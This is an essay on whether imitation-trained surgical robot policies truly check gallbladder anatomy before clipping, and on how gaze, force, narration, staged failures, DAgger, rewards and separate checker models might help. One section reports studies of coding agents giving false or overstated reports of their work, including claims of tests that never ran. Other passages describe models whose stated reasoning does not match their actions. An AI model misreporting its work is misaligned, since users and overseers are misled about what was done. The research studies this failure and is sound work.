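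A small pilot in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) found a similar gap. Models trained on corrections became better at predicting the text of new corrections, but when they had to continue from an error themselves, they did worse than models given the standard training. The pilot tested each model on only 20 to 25 held-out questions, most of which the original models already answered correctly, so the drop may not generalise.

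Imitation can reduce checking while making the reasoning look more thorough. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), a model trained on worked examples wrote longer solutions than the original model but backtracked less (14.4 versus 24.2 on the paper's measure). Reinforcement learning left overall backtracking about the same but shifted it towards problems the model could solve.

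Other results are more positive. *LogicTrack* (2026) cites experiments in which training on errors followed immediately by corrections improved reasoning. The clearest case of shown checks transferring to a model is in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025). They trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Qwen had often verified results and abandoned failing approaches from the start, whereas Llama rarely did.

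They then trained Llama on examples of these behaviours and repeated the reinforcement learning, after which Llama matched Qwen. Examples with blank or placeholder reasoning left it at about 30% to 35%, even when they were as long as the real ones, so extra length did not explain the improvement. Examples that showed the behaviours but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. The examples apparently got Llama to start using the behaviours, and reinforcement learning strengthened them where they led to correct answers.

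Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. Kang and colleagues compared two maths models before and after it, and found that first-answer accuracy rose by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of reflection rose by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. The tasks may explain the difference. In Countdown, the question includes the target, so a model only has to compare two numbers to check its answer. A maths problem usually supplies nothing to compare the answer with, so a model that made a mistake may well make it again when checking.

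Surgery has both kinds of check. Once the tissue is cleared away, counting the tubes that enter the gallbladder is like comparing a result with a target. Deciding whether the triangle is clear enough depends on the same perception that may have misled the surgeon. I therefore expect the count to transfer more easily, though nobody has tested this.

The timing of a check matters too. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million written solutions and found a change of approach midway in about 6% of them. These solutions were usually less accurate than the rest. But when the researchers told an uncertain model to reconsider and try again, accuracy on one maths test rose by 8.4 points. Most of these training experiments used small models, so the strongest current models may check themselves better.

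A model can also keep checking its work after the outward signs of checking disappear. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "too high" about its Countdown attempts, but it still tried combinations until it found one that worked. An engineer who counted only the comments would have concluded that it had stopped checking.

### Reports of checks

A surgical policy could also state that it has confirmed the anatomy. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run software, already make similar statements when they report on their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 such reports with records of what the agents had done and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%).

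They separately analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 13 of these, the agent had misreported what it did or when, and in 21 it had misstated the outcome of a check. Agents overstated what they had achieved much more often (235 claims), sometimes after running a real test. One agent tested a software plugin with a stand-in for the program it would connect to, then assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung when the user tried it. A surgical policy could similarly look at the front of the gallbladder, find nothing wrong and report that it had confirmed the whole view.

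Agents sometimes report tests they never ran. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes six unsupported reports from agents that had built new software. In four of them, the agent said that the code worked or had passed verification, although the relevant code had never run in its final form. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted failure or partial completion. If surgical policies behaved the same way, "anatomy not confirmed" would be more trustworthy than "anatomy confirmed".

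### Changing only what the check should reveal

Researchers have begun testing whether a driving model's stated reasoning affects what it does. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing written reasoning from driving models barely changed their planned routes, while removing information about the car's motion and navigation made the routes much worse. But *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) notes that comparing separately trained models cannot show whether a particular model uses its reasoning. It instead edits one model's reasoning and observes whether the route changes. In other trials, it removes an important object from the camera image.

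A surgical team could apply the same approach to the check before clipping, keeping the scene, lighting and instruments constant and changing only what the check should reveal.

| Scene | Right response |
|---|---|
| Normal anatomy | Clip |
| The common bile duct lies where the cystic duct usually does | Stop |
| Tissue covers the triangle | Dissect further or stop |
| A third tube enters the gallbladder, visible from the front | Stop or trace the tube |
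| A third tube enters the gallbladder, visible only from behind | Look behind, then stop or trace the tube |
| Blood or tissue appears somewhere harmless | Clip |

The team would probably need artificial organs, because isolated pig gallbladders may lack the common bile duct. Swapping the cystic duct and artery would reveal less, because the surgeon intends to clip both. Unlike SurgVIL's trials on abnormal tissue, this test would have to leave the tubes unmarked, give the policy a way to stop, and count a correct stop as a success.

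The main measurement is the probability of clipping when the check should pass, minus the probability when it should fail. A policy that performs the check perfectly scores one, and a policy that only copies its appearance scores zero. The test needs the harmless change because a policy could also score one by stopping whenever a picture looked unfamiliar.

| What the policy does | What it would show |
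|---|---|
| Clips in every scene | It reproduces the check without using the result |
| Stops only in the unsafe scenes | It performs the check, at least for these dangers |
| Stops after any change, even a harmless one | It reacts to unfamiliar pictures, not to the anatomy |
| Stops in every scene, including the normal one | It is cautious but cannot tell safe from unsafe |
| Stops for a third tube but clips the common bile duct | It counts tubes but does not identify them |
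| Misses the third tube only when it is behind the gallbladder | It moves the camera but does not use what the rear view shows |
| Hesitates in unsafe scenes, then clips | It detects a difference but does not act on it |

The last policy would resemble the trainees who gave a video a failing score but said they would cut anyway. More training in recognising anatomy would not help it much, because it already reacts to the danger.

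The team should also change the check while keeping the anatomy the same. It could draw the camera back for the policy but point it at the abdominal wall. If the policy then clips, it is using the camera movement itself as the cue to clip. If the policy also states that the anatomy is confirmed, the team could change that statement to "not confirmed" and see whether the policy still clips. A policy might stop correctly even if its statement has no effect on its actions, in which case the surgeon should not rely on the statement to learn why it stopped.

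Staging the dangerous scenes makes the test far smaller than a trial in which they arise by chance. If a policy stopped in all of 59 independent unsafe scenes, we could be 95% confident that its chance of clipping in such a scene was below 5%. If such scenes arose in three of every 1,000 operations, the policy would clip wrongly in fewer than 0.15 per 1,000. This holds only if the staged scenes are as deceptive as real ones, which a bright plastic tube in plain view is not. The team would need to model some of them on Way and colleagues' class III tapes, where the common bile duct seemed to run straight into the gallbladder.

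## Can checks be taught together with the motions?

If a policy clips the tube in every staged scene, the engineer has to change its training. More detailed recordings could capture what the expert saw, felt or thought, and recordings of different operations could show what the expert does when a check fails. The engineer could also let the policy practise, with a surgeon or a simulator judging its attempts.

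### Recording where the expert looks

A person usually looks at the evidence before acting on it, but ordinary robot data don't include eye movements. For *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people steer a robot through 40 tasks, such as opening a rice cooker, while watching its camera feed on a screen. Over 12,000 demonstrations, an eye tracker recorded 300 times a second where in the picture they were looking.

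The policy never receives this gaze data as input. It influences training through an extra penalty:

total penalty = action penalty + λ · D(G ‖ S)

Here G is a map of where the person looked, S is a map of how much weight the network gives each part of the image, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and λ sets how much gaze counts. Across 18 tasks with 100 trials each, using gaze raised the average success rate from 48.1% to 58.6%. Success depended heavily on λ. On six of the tasks, the rate was 59.5% without gaze, 73.5% with λ at 0.001, and 38.0% with λ at 10.

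Human gaze evidently points to useful parts of a picture. But stopping was never the right response in these 18 tasks, so the results can't show whether a policy learned to check. A surgical policy trained this way might attend closely to the triangle and still clip without confirming what was there.

Gaze is also harder to record in an operating theatre, where the surgeon stands over a metre from the screen. In *SurgGaze*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested two wearable eye trackers in a simulated theatre and found average errors of 310 and 583 pixels. The cystic artery spans only about 200 pixels on such a screen, so the raw data could place a surgeon's gaze on the wrong structure. To correct the error, they used moments when the surgeon is almost certainly looking at the instrument's tip, such as when it first touches tissue. In five live gallbladder removals, the share of gaze samples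 that fell in the area the surgeon was talking about rose from 11% to 86%.

Surgeons look away from the instrument for many checks, for example to follow a duct down towards the duodenum. The correction may still work for these checks, since Wang and colleagues tested it on places that surgeons mentioned aloud, but they had no such reference for silent glances.

A learner that moves like an expert does not necessarily look where an expert looks. Liu, Donaldson and colleagues (2021), in *Developing Expert Gaze Pattern in Laparoscopic Surgery Requires More than Behavioral Training*, trained five novices to move small objects between pegs with laparoscopic instruments. After nearly three hours of practice, their scores for speed and errors did not differ significantly from those of three surgeons. But the surgeons spent 22.5% of the time looking at the peg where the object was about to go, and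 the novices only 9.3%. The sample of eight people is tiny, and the evidence from live surgery is even more limited. *Technical Report of Successful Deployment of Tandem Visual Tracking* compares one expert with one trainee during a gallbladder removal. The expert's gaze stayed longer on the operative site during clipping and dissection for the critical view.

Even perfect gaze data would not show what the surgeon concluded. For example, a surgeon about to cut the common bile duct by mistake is probably looking straight at it.

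### Letting the policy move the camera

A duct behind the gallbladder can't be seen from the front, however closely a learner examines that view. The robot in *Vision in Action* has a camera on a flexible neck. The demonstrator wears a headset that shows only what this camera sees, and the policy learns by behaviour cloning to move the neck as well as the arms. This policy outperformed one with fixed chest and wrist cameras by 45% on average across three tasks.

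In one of these tasks, a cup stood on either the upper or the lower tier of a shelf. The demonstrators always looked at the lower tier first and tried the upper one if they didn't find the cup. The recordings therefore contained both results of the first look and the different action that followed each.

Adding the wrist cameras to the movable camera lowered success by 18% on average, possibly because the wrist cameras' views were often blocked and the dataset was small. The policy also had no memory of where it had already searched, and a surgical policy would need that memory to use a rear view.

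*HALOMI* (2026) reports an even larger effect in a humanoid robot. When the researchers disabled its head movement, success at putting a towel in a basket fell from 80% to 10%. The robot could often still pick up the towel, but it couldn't find the basket. *ActiveUMI* (2025) also reports that a movable camera worked better than fixed ones. It suggests that the policy could use the camera to verify a grasp when needed, but does not test that explanation separately.

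In these tasks, a robot that doesn't look usually fails immediately. But a surgical robot that never looked behind the gallbladder would nearly always succeed, so engineers would be unlikely to notice the omission from its success rate.

Surgical robots can log camera movements without an eye tracker. On a da Vinci robot, the surgeon holds down a pedal to make the hand controls move the camera instead of the instruments. *Expanded Comprehensive Robotic Cholecystectomy Dataset (CRCD)*, by Oh, Borgioli and colleagues (2024), includes the camera's position and pedal use from seven surgeons operating on pig livers outside the body. The paper also presents a model that predicts pedal use. In the best version, 99.6% of the camera presses it predicted were real, and it caught 97.7% of all presses.

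This is weaker evidence about checking than it sounds. The model received the positions of the robot's arms and controls but no images, so it had no access to what the surgeon wanted to see. It may also have recognised some pedal presses by their effects, since the hand controls move the camera while the pedal is down. The surgeons also skipped cutting the duct and artery, so the recordings never show a surgeon looking and then deciding to cut them.

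Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-Supervised Autonomous Laparoscopic Camera Control via Event-Driven Graph Mining*, extracted common patterns of camera handling from surgical video and used them to train a robotic camera holder. On artificial and pig tissue, the holder kept the picture steadier and better centred than junior surgeons did. But Zhou and colleagues consider some adjustments impossible to infer reliably from the picture because they depend on the surgeon's intent, so they let the surgeon give spoken commands. A second look at a doubtful duct is probably one of those adjustments, so a camera policy that learns from video could miss it.

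### Adding touch

Force data have produced the clearest improvement in a surgical task. In *Force-Aware Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (2025), Abdelaal, Fang and colleagues trained two policies on the same 60 demonstrations of grasping and lifting a flap of silicone tissue, but gave only one of them readings from a force sensor. They tested each policy 50 times on the training sample and 50 times on a stiffer one that looked the same.

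| | With force data | Without force data |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the training sample | 76% | 26% |
| Success on the stiffer sample | 70% | 20% |
| Average force on the training sample | 0.29 newtons | 0.47 newtons |
| Average force on the stiffer sample | 0.40 newtons | 0.84 newtons |

Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that the readings let the policy detect when the instrument had touched the tissue, which is when it should open the jaws for a grasp. With vision alone, the policy sometimes grasped air or had to press until the tissue visibly deformed. Because the tissue's height varied, the right action depended on the contact signal in every demonstration, so behaviour cloning could learn to use it.

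A force sensor may not help with identifying a duct, because Hugh found no firm evidence that touch helps surgeons do it. The sensor in this experiment also sat underneath the tissue, which is impossible in a patient, although some newer surgical robots have built-in force sensors.

### Teaching the expert's reasons

A surgeon's silent judgement leaves nothing for a sensor to record, but the surgeon can put it into words. Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, proposed training a policy on what demonstrators think as well as what they do. One network predicts the demonstrator's next thought, and a second predicts the action given that thought. For each step, the penalty is

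−α log π(thought | task, observations, earlier thoughts) − log π(action | task, observations, thought)

where α sets how much the thoughts count. Hu and Clune tested this in a simulated maze of rooms, keys and locked doors. The policy learned faster than behaviour cloning and succeeded more often, and its lead grew on tasks harder than those in training. A network of nearly the same design that received no training on thoughts did worse, so extra size did not explain the result.

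The "thoughts" came from a program that solved the mazes by fixed rules. Hu and Clune translated its internal state into sentences such as "open red door to explore", then added a little noise. This is close to a best case, because each sentence described what determined the program's actions. Surgeons who narrate an operation leave out most of their decisions, as the filmed teachers did, and cognitive task analysis recovers only some of those they omit. Hu and Clune hope to use narrated online videos, but warn that a policy could also learn people's false but persuasive rationalisations. For example, it could learn one from a surgeon who says "this is the cystic duct" while clearing the common bile duct.

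An early version of their policy often got stuck during testing, switching back and forth between wrong thoughts. It had trained only on correct ones, so it had never practised recovering from a mistake. Gradually replacing the program's thoughts with the policy's own during training largely solved the problem. A surgical policy that had read only "anatomy confirmed" would similarly never have practised responding to "not confirmed".

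Later researchers have looked for easier ways to obtain reasons. *ThinkAct* (2025) describes one method, RAD, that prompts language models to write the reasoning for videos of people at work. Another method replaces words with a generated picture of the next subgoal. Reasons written after the fact are risky because a language model that sees a surgeon cut a duct can always write that the surgeon had identified it, whether or not that was true. A policy trained on such reasons would learn to say the duct had been identified before every cut, even when it hadn't been.

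Even a correct reason may not affect what the robot does. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) argues that supervised training cannot guarantee that written reasoning influences a robot's actions, however good the examples are. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a robot's written plan and the outcome of its actions a "faithfulness gap". According to *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), writing out reasoning before acting can make stronger robot models perform worse.

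*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) tested four driving models on 66 street scenes with added hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist. The models' reasoning and planned route were both appropriate in only 4.5% to 7.6% of cases. One model's written reasoning called for slowing down for a cyclist, but its plan was to speed up.

The best of the four models was rewarded for keeping the scene, the stated reasons and the route consistent. In ordinary driving scenes, 61% of its answers were fully consistent, compared with 43% for a model rewarded only for accurate routes, but its route errors were about 4% higher. With the added hazards, the improvement was only from three scenes to five. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can write consistent reasons and still choose its action some other way.

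### Filming operations in which the expert stops

Gaze, force and narration add detail to a recording, but the policy also needs to train on operations in which the check fails and the surgeon dissects further, takes an X-ray or switches to a bailout procedure. SRT-H's recovery demonstrations taught the robot to correct its aim this way. The same approach should work for checking anatomy if the recording includes whatever made the surgeon stop.

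The most informative recordings would come in pairs that differ only in how many structures the surgeon finds entering the gallbladder. In both recordings, the surgeon clears the tissue covering the triangle, then clips if there are two structures or traces the third if there are three. Since the dissection looks the same up to that point, only the number of structures predicts what the surgeon does next.

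Collecting such cases from hospitals would be slow, and some would contain mistakes. Surgeons may misread a cholangiogram and carry on, as many did in Way and colleagues' series. Training on those recordings without labelling them would teach the policy to ignore a failed check. Staged cases on artificial organs avoid this because the team knows the true anatomy.

However, the demonstrator must not know the answer in advance. In the hidden-block experiment, operators who already knew where the block was had no need to look for it, and the robot learned to guess. A surgeon who has been told that the next organ has a misplaced duct might likewise stop without looking for the evidence. The team should therefore shuffle the organs, avoid telling the surgeon which ones are dangerous, and make sure that those do not differ from the rest in colour or texture.

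Staging also lets the team choose how often the check fails. If it fails in half of the operations, using the result can lower the average training penalty at this decision by up to 0.69, compared with up to 0.02 if it fails in three per 1,000.

However, the policy will overestimate the danger in ordinary patients. Suppose it assigns a scene a 50% chance of being dangerous. If only three operations per 1,000 are dangerous, the same evidence would imply a risk of about 0.3%. The engineer can correct for this by dividing the policy's odds of danger by 332, the ratio of safe to dangerous operations. Leaving in some of the excess caution may be sensible, since a needless second look does far less harm than a cut duct.

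### Correcting the learner's own attempts

A surgeon's recordings rarely show the bad situations a beginner gets into. The usual remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), a form of on-policy training. An expert marks the right action in each situation the policy reaches. The engineer then adds these corrections to the data, retrains the policy and repeats the cycle.

For example, a policy might clear half the triangle and then reach for the clip applier. An expert surgeon might never do this, in which case the original demonstrations would not show what to do next. With DAgger, the surgeon labels that state "keep dissecting", which gives the policy an example of a failed check caused by its own mistake. These failures are most common early in training, when the examples are most useful.

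The surgeon has to intervene before the cut, so the early rounds should be done on artificial organs. DAgger also doesn't make unusual anatomy more common. If the common bile duct lies in the wrong place in three of every 1,000 organs, it will appear there in about three of the policy's first 1,000 attempts.

The policy will still average corrections that rely on an X-ray it doesn't receive. If the surgeon sees only the image the policy receives, the illusion that causes the policy's error may also fool the surgeon, who would then mark "cut" on the common bile duct. The next round of training would reinforce the error.

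### Why one injury in 1,000 teaches so little

A policy's mistakes in a simulator don't harm real patients, so it could in principle learn the check from outcomes through reinforcement learning, without an expert demonstrating it. *Look, Focus, Act* (2025) describes a robot, EyeRobot, that learned where to look through reinforcement learning, with rewards for eye movements that improved its handling of objects. But looking in the right place presumably helped EyeRobot in many attempts, while looking for a misplaced duct helps very rarely.

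Suppose the tube is the wrong duct in one simulated operation per 1,000. The policy gets 1 point for a completed operation, 0 for stopping and −100 for an injury, and each check subtracts 0.01 points because it takes time. A policy that always cuts without checking averages 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899 points. One that checks perfectly averages 0.999 − 0.01 = 0.989, which is 0.09 points higher.

Over a short run, the scores will usually show the opposite, because a batch of 100 operations has a 90% chance of containing no dangerous case. In such a batch, the policy that checks scores 0.99 per operation and the one that always cuts scores 1.00, so training rewards skipping the check.

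The tenth batch can outweigh the others, but the signal is noisy. If a policy always cuts, its score has a standard deviation of 101 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 3.2 points per operation, which is 35 times the 0.09-point difference the engineer wants to detect. Each policy would need about (2 × 3.2 / 0.09)² ≈ 5,000 operations for that difference to reach two standard errors.

A harsher penalty for injury barely helps, because it increases the noise along with the difference. If a share f of operations is dangerous, the number of operations needed can't fall below about 4(1 − f)/f, however large the penalty. This minimum is roughly 4,000 when f is one in 1,000, 36 when f is one in 10, and about four when f is one half. Oversampling hard cases lowers the minimum by raising f.

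The policy must also try the right behaviour before any reward can strengthen it. Suppose an untrained policy looks behind the gallbladder in one operation out of 20 and, after looking, stops one time in 10. If one case in 1,000 were dangerous, it would look and stop in a dangerous case only once in 200,000 operations. If half the cases were dangerous, it would do so once in 400. Demonstrations that include the check would further reduce the number of operations needed, much as examples of verification helped the Llama model learn from later rewards.

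The engineer can also reward the check itself. A simulator contains the true anatomy, so it can score the policy's findings, such as how many structures enter the gallbladder or whether any tissue still hides the triangle. These scores provide feedback in every operation. Many checks will fail, because every operation starts with the triangle covered, so the policy can practise thousands of times recognising an inadequate view and dissecting further before it encounters a misplaced duct.

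If the policy is rewarded for moving the camera, it will learn to do that whether or not it checks anything. It should instead be rewarded for a correct finding and penalised if it clips after finding that the view is inadequate. If the simulated ducts are easier to tell apart than real ones, the policy may learn a check that fails in patients. The simulator tested with SRT-H had no examples of a cut through the wrong tube to learn from, so it would be poorly suited to practising this check.

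### The methods compared

Most of the evidence below comes from tasks other than identifying a duct.

| Method | Gap it addresses | Evidence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye gaze | Silent looks at the recorded picture | Success on 18 robot tasks rose from 48% to 59% | Shows where the expert looked, not what the expert concluded |
| Movable camera | Evidence outside a fixed view | Large gains in finding hidden objects | The policy may copy the look and ignore the result |
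| Camera and pedal logs | When and where the surgeon moved the view | A model predicted pedal use on pig organs | Do not record why the surgeon looked |
| Force | Cues the surgeon feels | 76% success against 26% at lifting silicone tissue | May not help to identify a duct |
| Narration and written reasons | Silent judgements | Faster learning in a simulated maze | Experts omit or invent reasons, and the policy may not act on them |
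| Real operations in which the surgeon stops | No examples of failed checks | Indirect, from SRT-H's recovery demonstrations | Rare, and surgeons sometimes misread the anatomy |
| Staged failures | No examples of failed checks | Indirect, from the hidden-block experiment | Artificial organs may be less deceptive than patients |
| Expert correction (DAgger) | Situations that only the learner reaches | Operators' corrections raised success at inserting a plug from 10% to 53% | The expert may share the illusion or use evidence the policy lacks |
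| Reward for outcomes | Checks that experts skip or never show | A robot learned useful eye movements from reward | Needs thousands of operations unless hard cases are oversampled |
| Reward for correct findings | Checks copied without using the result | A reward for zooming in on the right detail reduced false answers about images | Needs a simulator with realistic hidden anatomy |

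## Can a separate system check before the cut?

An engineer could also leave the policy as it is and add a checker, a second model that watches the operation and blocks the clip applier until it confirms the anatomy. The checker's task is easier to learn than the policy's. An imitator trained on recordings in which surgeons clip without the full critical view of safety learns to do the same. But experts can label the view in those recordings as inadequate, which gives the checker many examples of failed checks to learn from.

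### From a picture to a pause

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Assessment of Critical View of Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, built a checker whose steps are easy to follow. The software first segments the image, which means labelling each pixel as liver, gallbladder, fat, cystic duct and so on. It uses these labels to find a four-sided region between the duct, the gallbladder and the liver. Then it applies one rule per criterion:

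- The triangle is clear if the region contains no fat pixels and more than 100 liver pixels.
- The lower gallbladder is off the liver if more than 100 pixels of cystic plate are visible.
- Two structures enter the gallbladder if the region contains exactly one patch of cystic duct and one of cystic artery.

A frame passes only if it meets all three rules. The last has a serious gap, because the software has no label for the common bile duct. If that duct looks like a cystic duct, the software will probably label it as one and count it towards a pass.

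Many newer checkers replace the rules with a neural network that gives a probability for each criterion. In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) multiply the three probabilities each second, so three scores of 0.9 give a combined score of 0.73. Because one frame can be misleading, they take the lowest combined score from the last three seconds and confirm the view when it reaches a threshold. Until then, the surgeon should keep verifying.

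The engineer sets the threshold using labelled videos, for example so that no more than 10% of inadequate views pass. If a view scored below the threshold, a robot would hold back the clip applier while the policy dissected further or a surgeon took over.

### How well do current models judge the view?

DeepCVS, which Mascagni and colleagues published in 2022, segmented the anatomy and passed the result to a small network that assessed the three criteria. GoNoGoNet, from Madani's group, marks where it is safe or dangerous to dissect, but does not assess whether the surgeon has identified the duct. Two public datasets followed. Cholec80-CVS added scores for each criterion to an existing collection of videos, and in Endoscapes the same three people labelled every case. But laboratories still used inconsistent labels, often from non-experts, which, according to SAGES, made it impossible to compare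 their models.

SAGES therefore organised a competition, which *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes. Hospitals in 24 countries supplied 1,000 videos, each covering the 90 seconds before the first clip. Three experts from a pool of 20 marked one frame every five seconds in each video. Thirteen teams trained models on 700 of the videos, and the organisers tested the models on the other 300.

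The main metric was average precision. A model ranks all the frames by how likely they are to meet a criterion, and it scores 100 if it ranks every frame that meets the criterion above all the others. A random ranking scores roughly the percentage of frames that meet the criterion. The table gives results for the team with the highest average.

| Criterion | Frames that meet it | Average precision | Accuracy | Frames on which all three experts agreed |
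|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only two structures enter the gallbladder | 12% | 57 | 90% | 77% |
| Triangle cleared | 24% | 85 | 89% | 73% |
| Lower gallbladder off the liver | 14% | 65 | 92% | 82% |

The model ranks frames far better than chance, but the accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. On the two-structures criterion, always answering "no" would be right in 88% of frames, and the model is right in 90%. This criterion also had the lowest average precision, although it is the one most directly connected with cutting the wrong duct.

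Performance was less stable across hospitals and equipment. The organisers divided the test videos into ten overlapping groups by features such as country, device and type of surgery. The same model's average precision for separating the gallbladder from the liver fell from 65 to 35 in its second-worst group. The organisers had also excluded operations that ended in a bailout, so the models were not tested on patients whose anatomy had made surgeons give up on the standard operation.

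Alapatt and colleagues conclude that the best systems are approaching expert level, but they compare the systems with an imaginary expert who takes the minority side whenever the three real experts disagree. No panel member could do worse than this imaginary expert, so the standard is low.

General-purpose AI models that interpret images have done much worse. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How to "train" a surgeon?*, tested 17 models, none with surgical training for the task, on 96 samples from Cholec80-CVS. One model gave the most common score for each criterion every time and was right in 71.2% of cases, averaged over the three criteria. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which is zero for agreement no better than chance and one for perfect agreement. The best model's kappa was 0.08.

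GPT-4o-mini was right in only 15.6% of cases, mostly because it credited surgeons with criteria they had not met. This error is dangerous in a checker because it could lead the checker to approve a cut too early. However, the only proprietary models in the comparison were GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, both small and far behind the strongest current models, so the result is weak evidence of how well the strongest models would do.

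### Training on experts who disagree

All these models learn from human scores. *Surgical quality assessment of critical view of safety in 283 laparoscopic cholecystectomy videos* (Grüter, Daams and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely such scores agree. One of 19 surgeons and one of 31 residents independently rated each unedited video on the six-point scale, with five as the pass mark.

| | Surgeon passes the view | Surgeon fails the view |
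|---|---|---|
| Resident passes the view | 98 | 30 |
| Resident fails the view | 52 | 103 |

They agreed on 201 of the 283 videos (71%). Two people who passed videos at these rates without watching them would agree on about half, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.42. For each criterion, the study also reports an intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability that is 1 when raters give identical scores. It was 0.50 for clearing the triangle, 0.64 for the cystic plate and 0.72 for the two structures. These values are for the average of two people's scores, and they imply about 0.34, 0.47 and 0.56 for a single rater.

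Grüter and colleagues conclude that residents can assess the view as well as surgeons can. Their design can't establish this, because only one surgeon rated each video. Two surgeons might have disagreed just as often as a surgeon and a resident. The raters also had no training in using the scale, which probably lowered agreement. The SAGES experts were trained and had to pass an exam, but they too agreed least about whether the triangle was clear.

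A model that perfectly copied the surgeons' scores would still disagree with the residents on 29% of the videos. Training on more videos would not help, because the surgeons and residents label the same videos differently. A model trained on many raters' scores learns something like the share of experts who would pass each view, much as behaviour cloning averages over a hidden variable. An engineer then has to decide how large a share is enough to pass a view.

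More raters would make the labels more consistent, but the labels would still record opinions about the view rather than which duct the surgeon cut. Xiang and colleagues point out that no dataset of this kind records bile duct injuries. If most of the experts misread a deceptive image, the model would learn their mistake as the correct answer.

### Where the false confirmations fall

Xiang and colleagues used the SAGES videos to test what happens when experts disagree. They set the checker's threshold on the 700 training videos so that about 10% of inadequate views would pass, then ran it once on the 300 test videos. It wrongly confirmed 25 of 238 inadequate views (10.5%), close to the target. One of the three experts had considered the view adequate in 39 of those 238 videos. The checker confirmed 8 of these disputed views (21%), compared with 17 of the other 199 (9%).

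Improving the model can make this worse. The engineer sets the threshold to allow a fixed rate of false confirmations. As the model gets better at rejecting clearly bad views, the engineer can lower the threshold, and more of the allowed errors then fall on disputed views. In the training videos, 27% of inadequate views were disputed. With the overall false confirmation rate fixed at 10%, cutting the rate for clearly bad views from 6% to 3% would raise the rate for disputed views from 21% to 29%.

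Xiang and colleagues prove that this pattern holds under certain assumptions, including that the panel is effectively a random draw from a larger pool of experts. The experimental evidence is weaker. Across 11 models, the more accurate ones tended to confirm more disputed views, but the result was also compatible with no relationship. The pattern's importance is debatable too. A disputed view is not necessarily more dangerous, and an ideal model might confirm one because most experts in the larger pool would have passed it.

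To protect against these errors, Xiang and colleagues chose a stricter threshold that also limited false confirmations among disputed views, in groups of hospitals and devices, and before the view was visible. On the test videos, the checker then confirmed only 2 of the 39 disputed views, but the share of adequate views it confirmed on time fell from 35% to 10%. Their model was weaker than the best in the competition, so a better one might lose fewer timely confirmations.

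Even the stricter threshold is meant only to keep errors below 10%, which Xiang and colleagues call lax for a check before clipping. To guarantee a lower rate, an engineer needs more disputed videos to set the threshold. At 90% confidence, a 10% limit requires at least 22 videos and a 1% limit requires at least 230, which is more than the 135 in the training set.

### What a checker would do in 1,000 operations

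Suppose a policy working alone would cut the wrong duct in 3 of 1,000 operations, and we add a checker that wrongly confirms 10% of dangerous scenes and wrongly blocks 5% of safe ones. These rates are illustrative, and the 5% rate is far better than any result above. The checker would stop 2.7 of the 3 wrong cuts but also interrupt about 50 of the 997 safe operations, so only about one interruption in 20 would prevent an injury.

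Xiang and colleagues' checker would interrupt far more often. With the ordinary threshold, it confirmed the view in 18% of the test videos, so it would interrupt about 820 of 1,000 similar operations. With the stricter threshold, it would interrupt about 950. Many of these interruptions would be correct by the SAGES standard, since experts judged the view adequate in only 21% of the test videos. A policy that dissected more thoroughly would trigger fewer interruptions.

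The calculation assumes that the checker is as reliable when the policy is wrong as it is in general. That is unlikely if both use the same picture. The policy goes wrong mainly when the common bile duct looks like the cystic duct, and those scenes are also the most likely to mislead the checker. Let c be the share of wrong cuts in which the picture misleads both. The checker confirms all of these and 10% of the rest, so 3 × (c + 0.1 × (1 − c)) wrong cuts remain.

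| Share of wrong cuts in which the picture misleads both | Wrong cuts stopped | Wrong cuts remaining | Safe operations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 0.3 | 50 |
| Half | 1.35 | 1.65 | 50 |
| Nine in ten | 0.27 | 2.73 | 50 |

The benefit nearly disappears, but the drawbacks stay the same. An engineer could easily miss this, because a test on ordinary inadequate views would show a 10% error rate in all three cases. The test should use scenes where the policy chose the wrong duct.

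A checker is less likely to make the same mistake as the policy if it has to judge the triangle, as the surgeons in Strasbourg did, rather than identify the duct. It might mistake the common bile duct for the cystic duct and still detect the tissue covering the place where they join.

Even a system that judged the critical view perfectly might not prevent every wrong cut. Way and colleagues found that misperception caused 97% of injuries. Alapatt and colleagues cite this finding for their claim that a proper critical view prevents over 97% of major injuries, but the study did not test whether the view prevents them.

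### A second reading or a second kind of evidence

Suppose the picture misleads both models in half of the wrong cuts, so that 1.65 remain. Adding another video model that also confirms the deceptive scenes but catches 90% of the other wrong cuts reduces the number only to about 1.5. Adding a mediocre test that catches just 60% of wrong ducts, but does not depend on how they look in the video, reduces it to 0.66. An independent test can therefore prevent more wrong cuts than another video model with a much better score.

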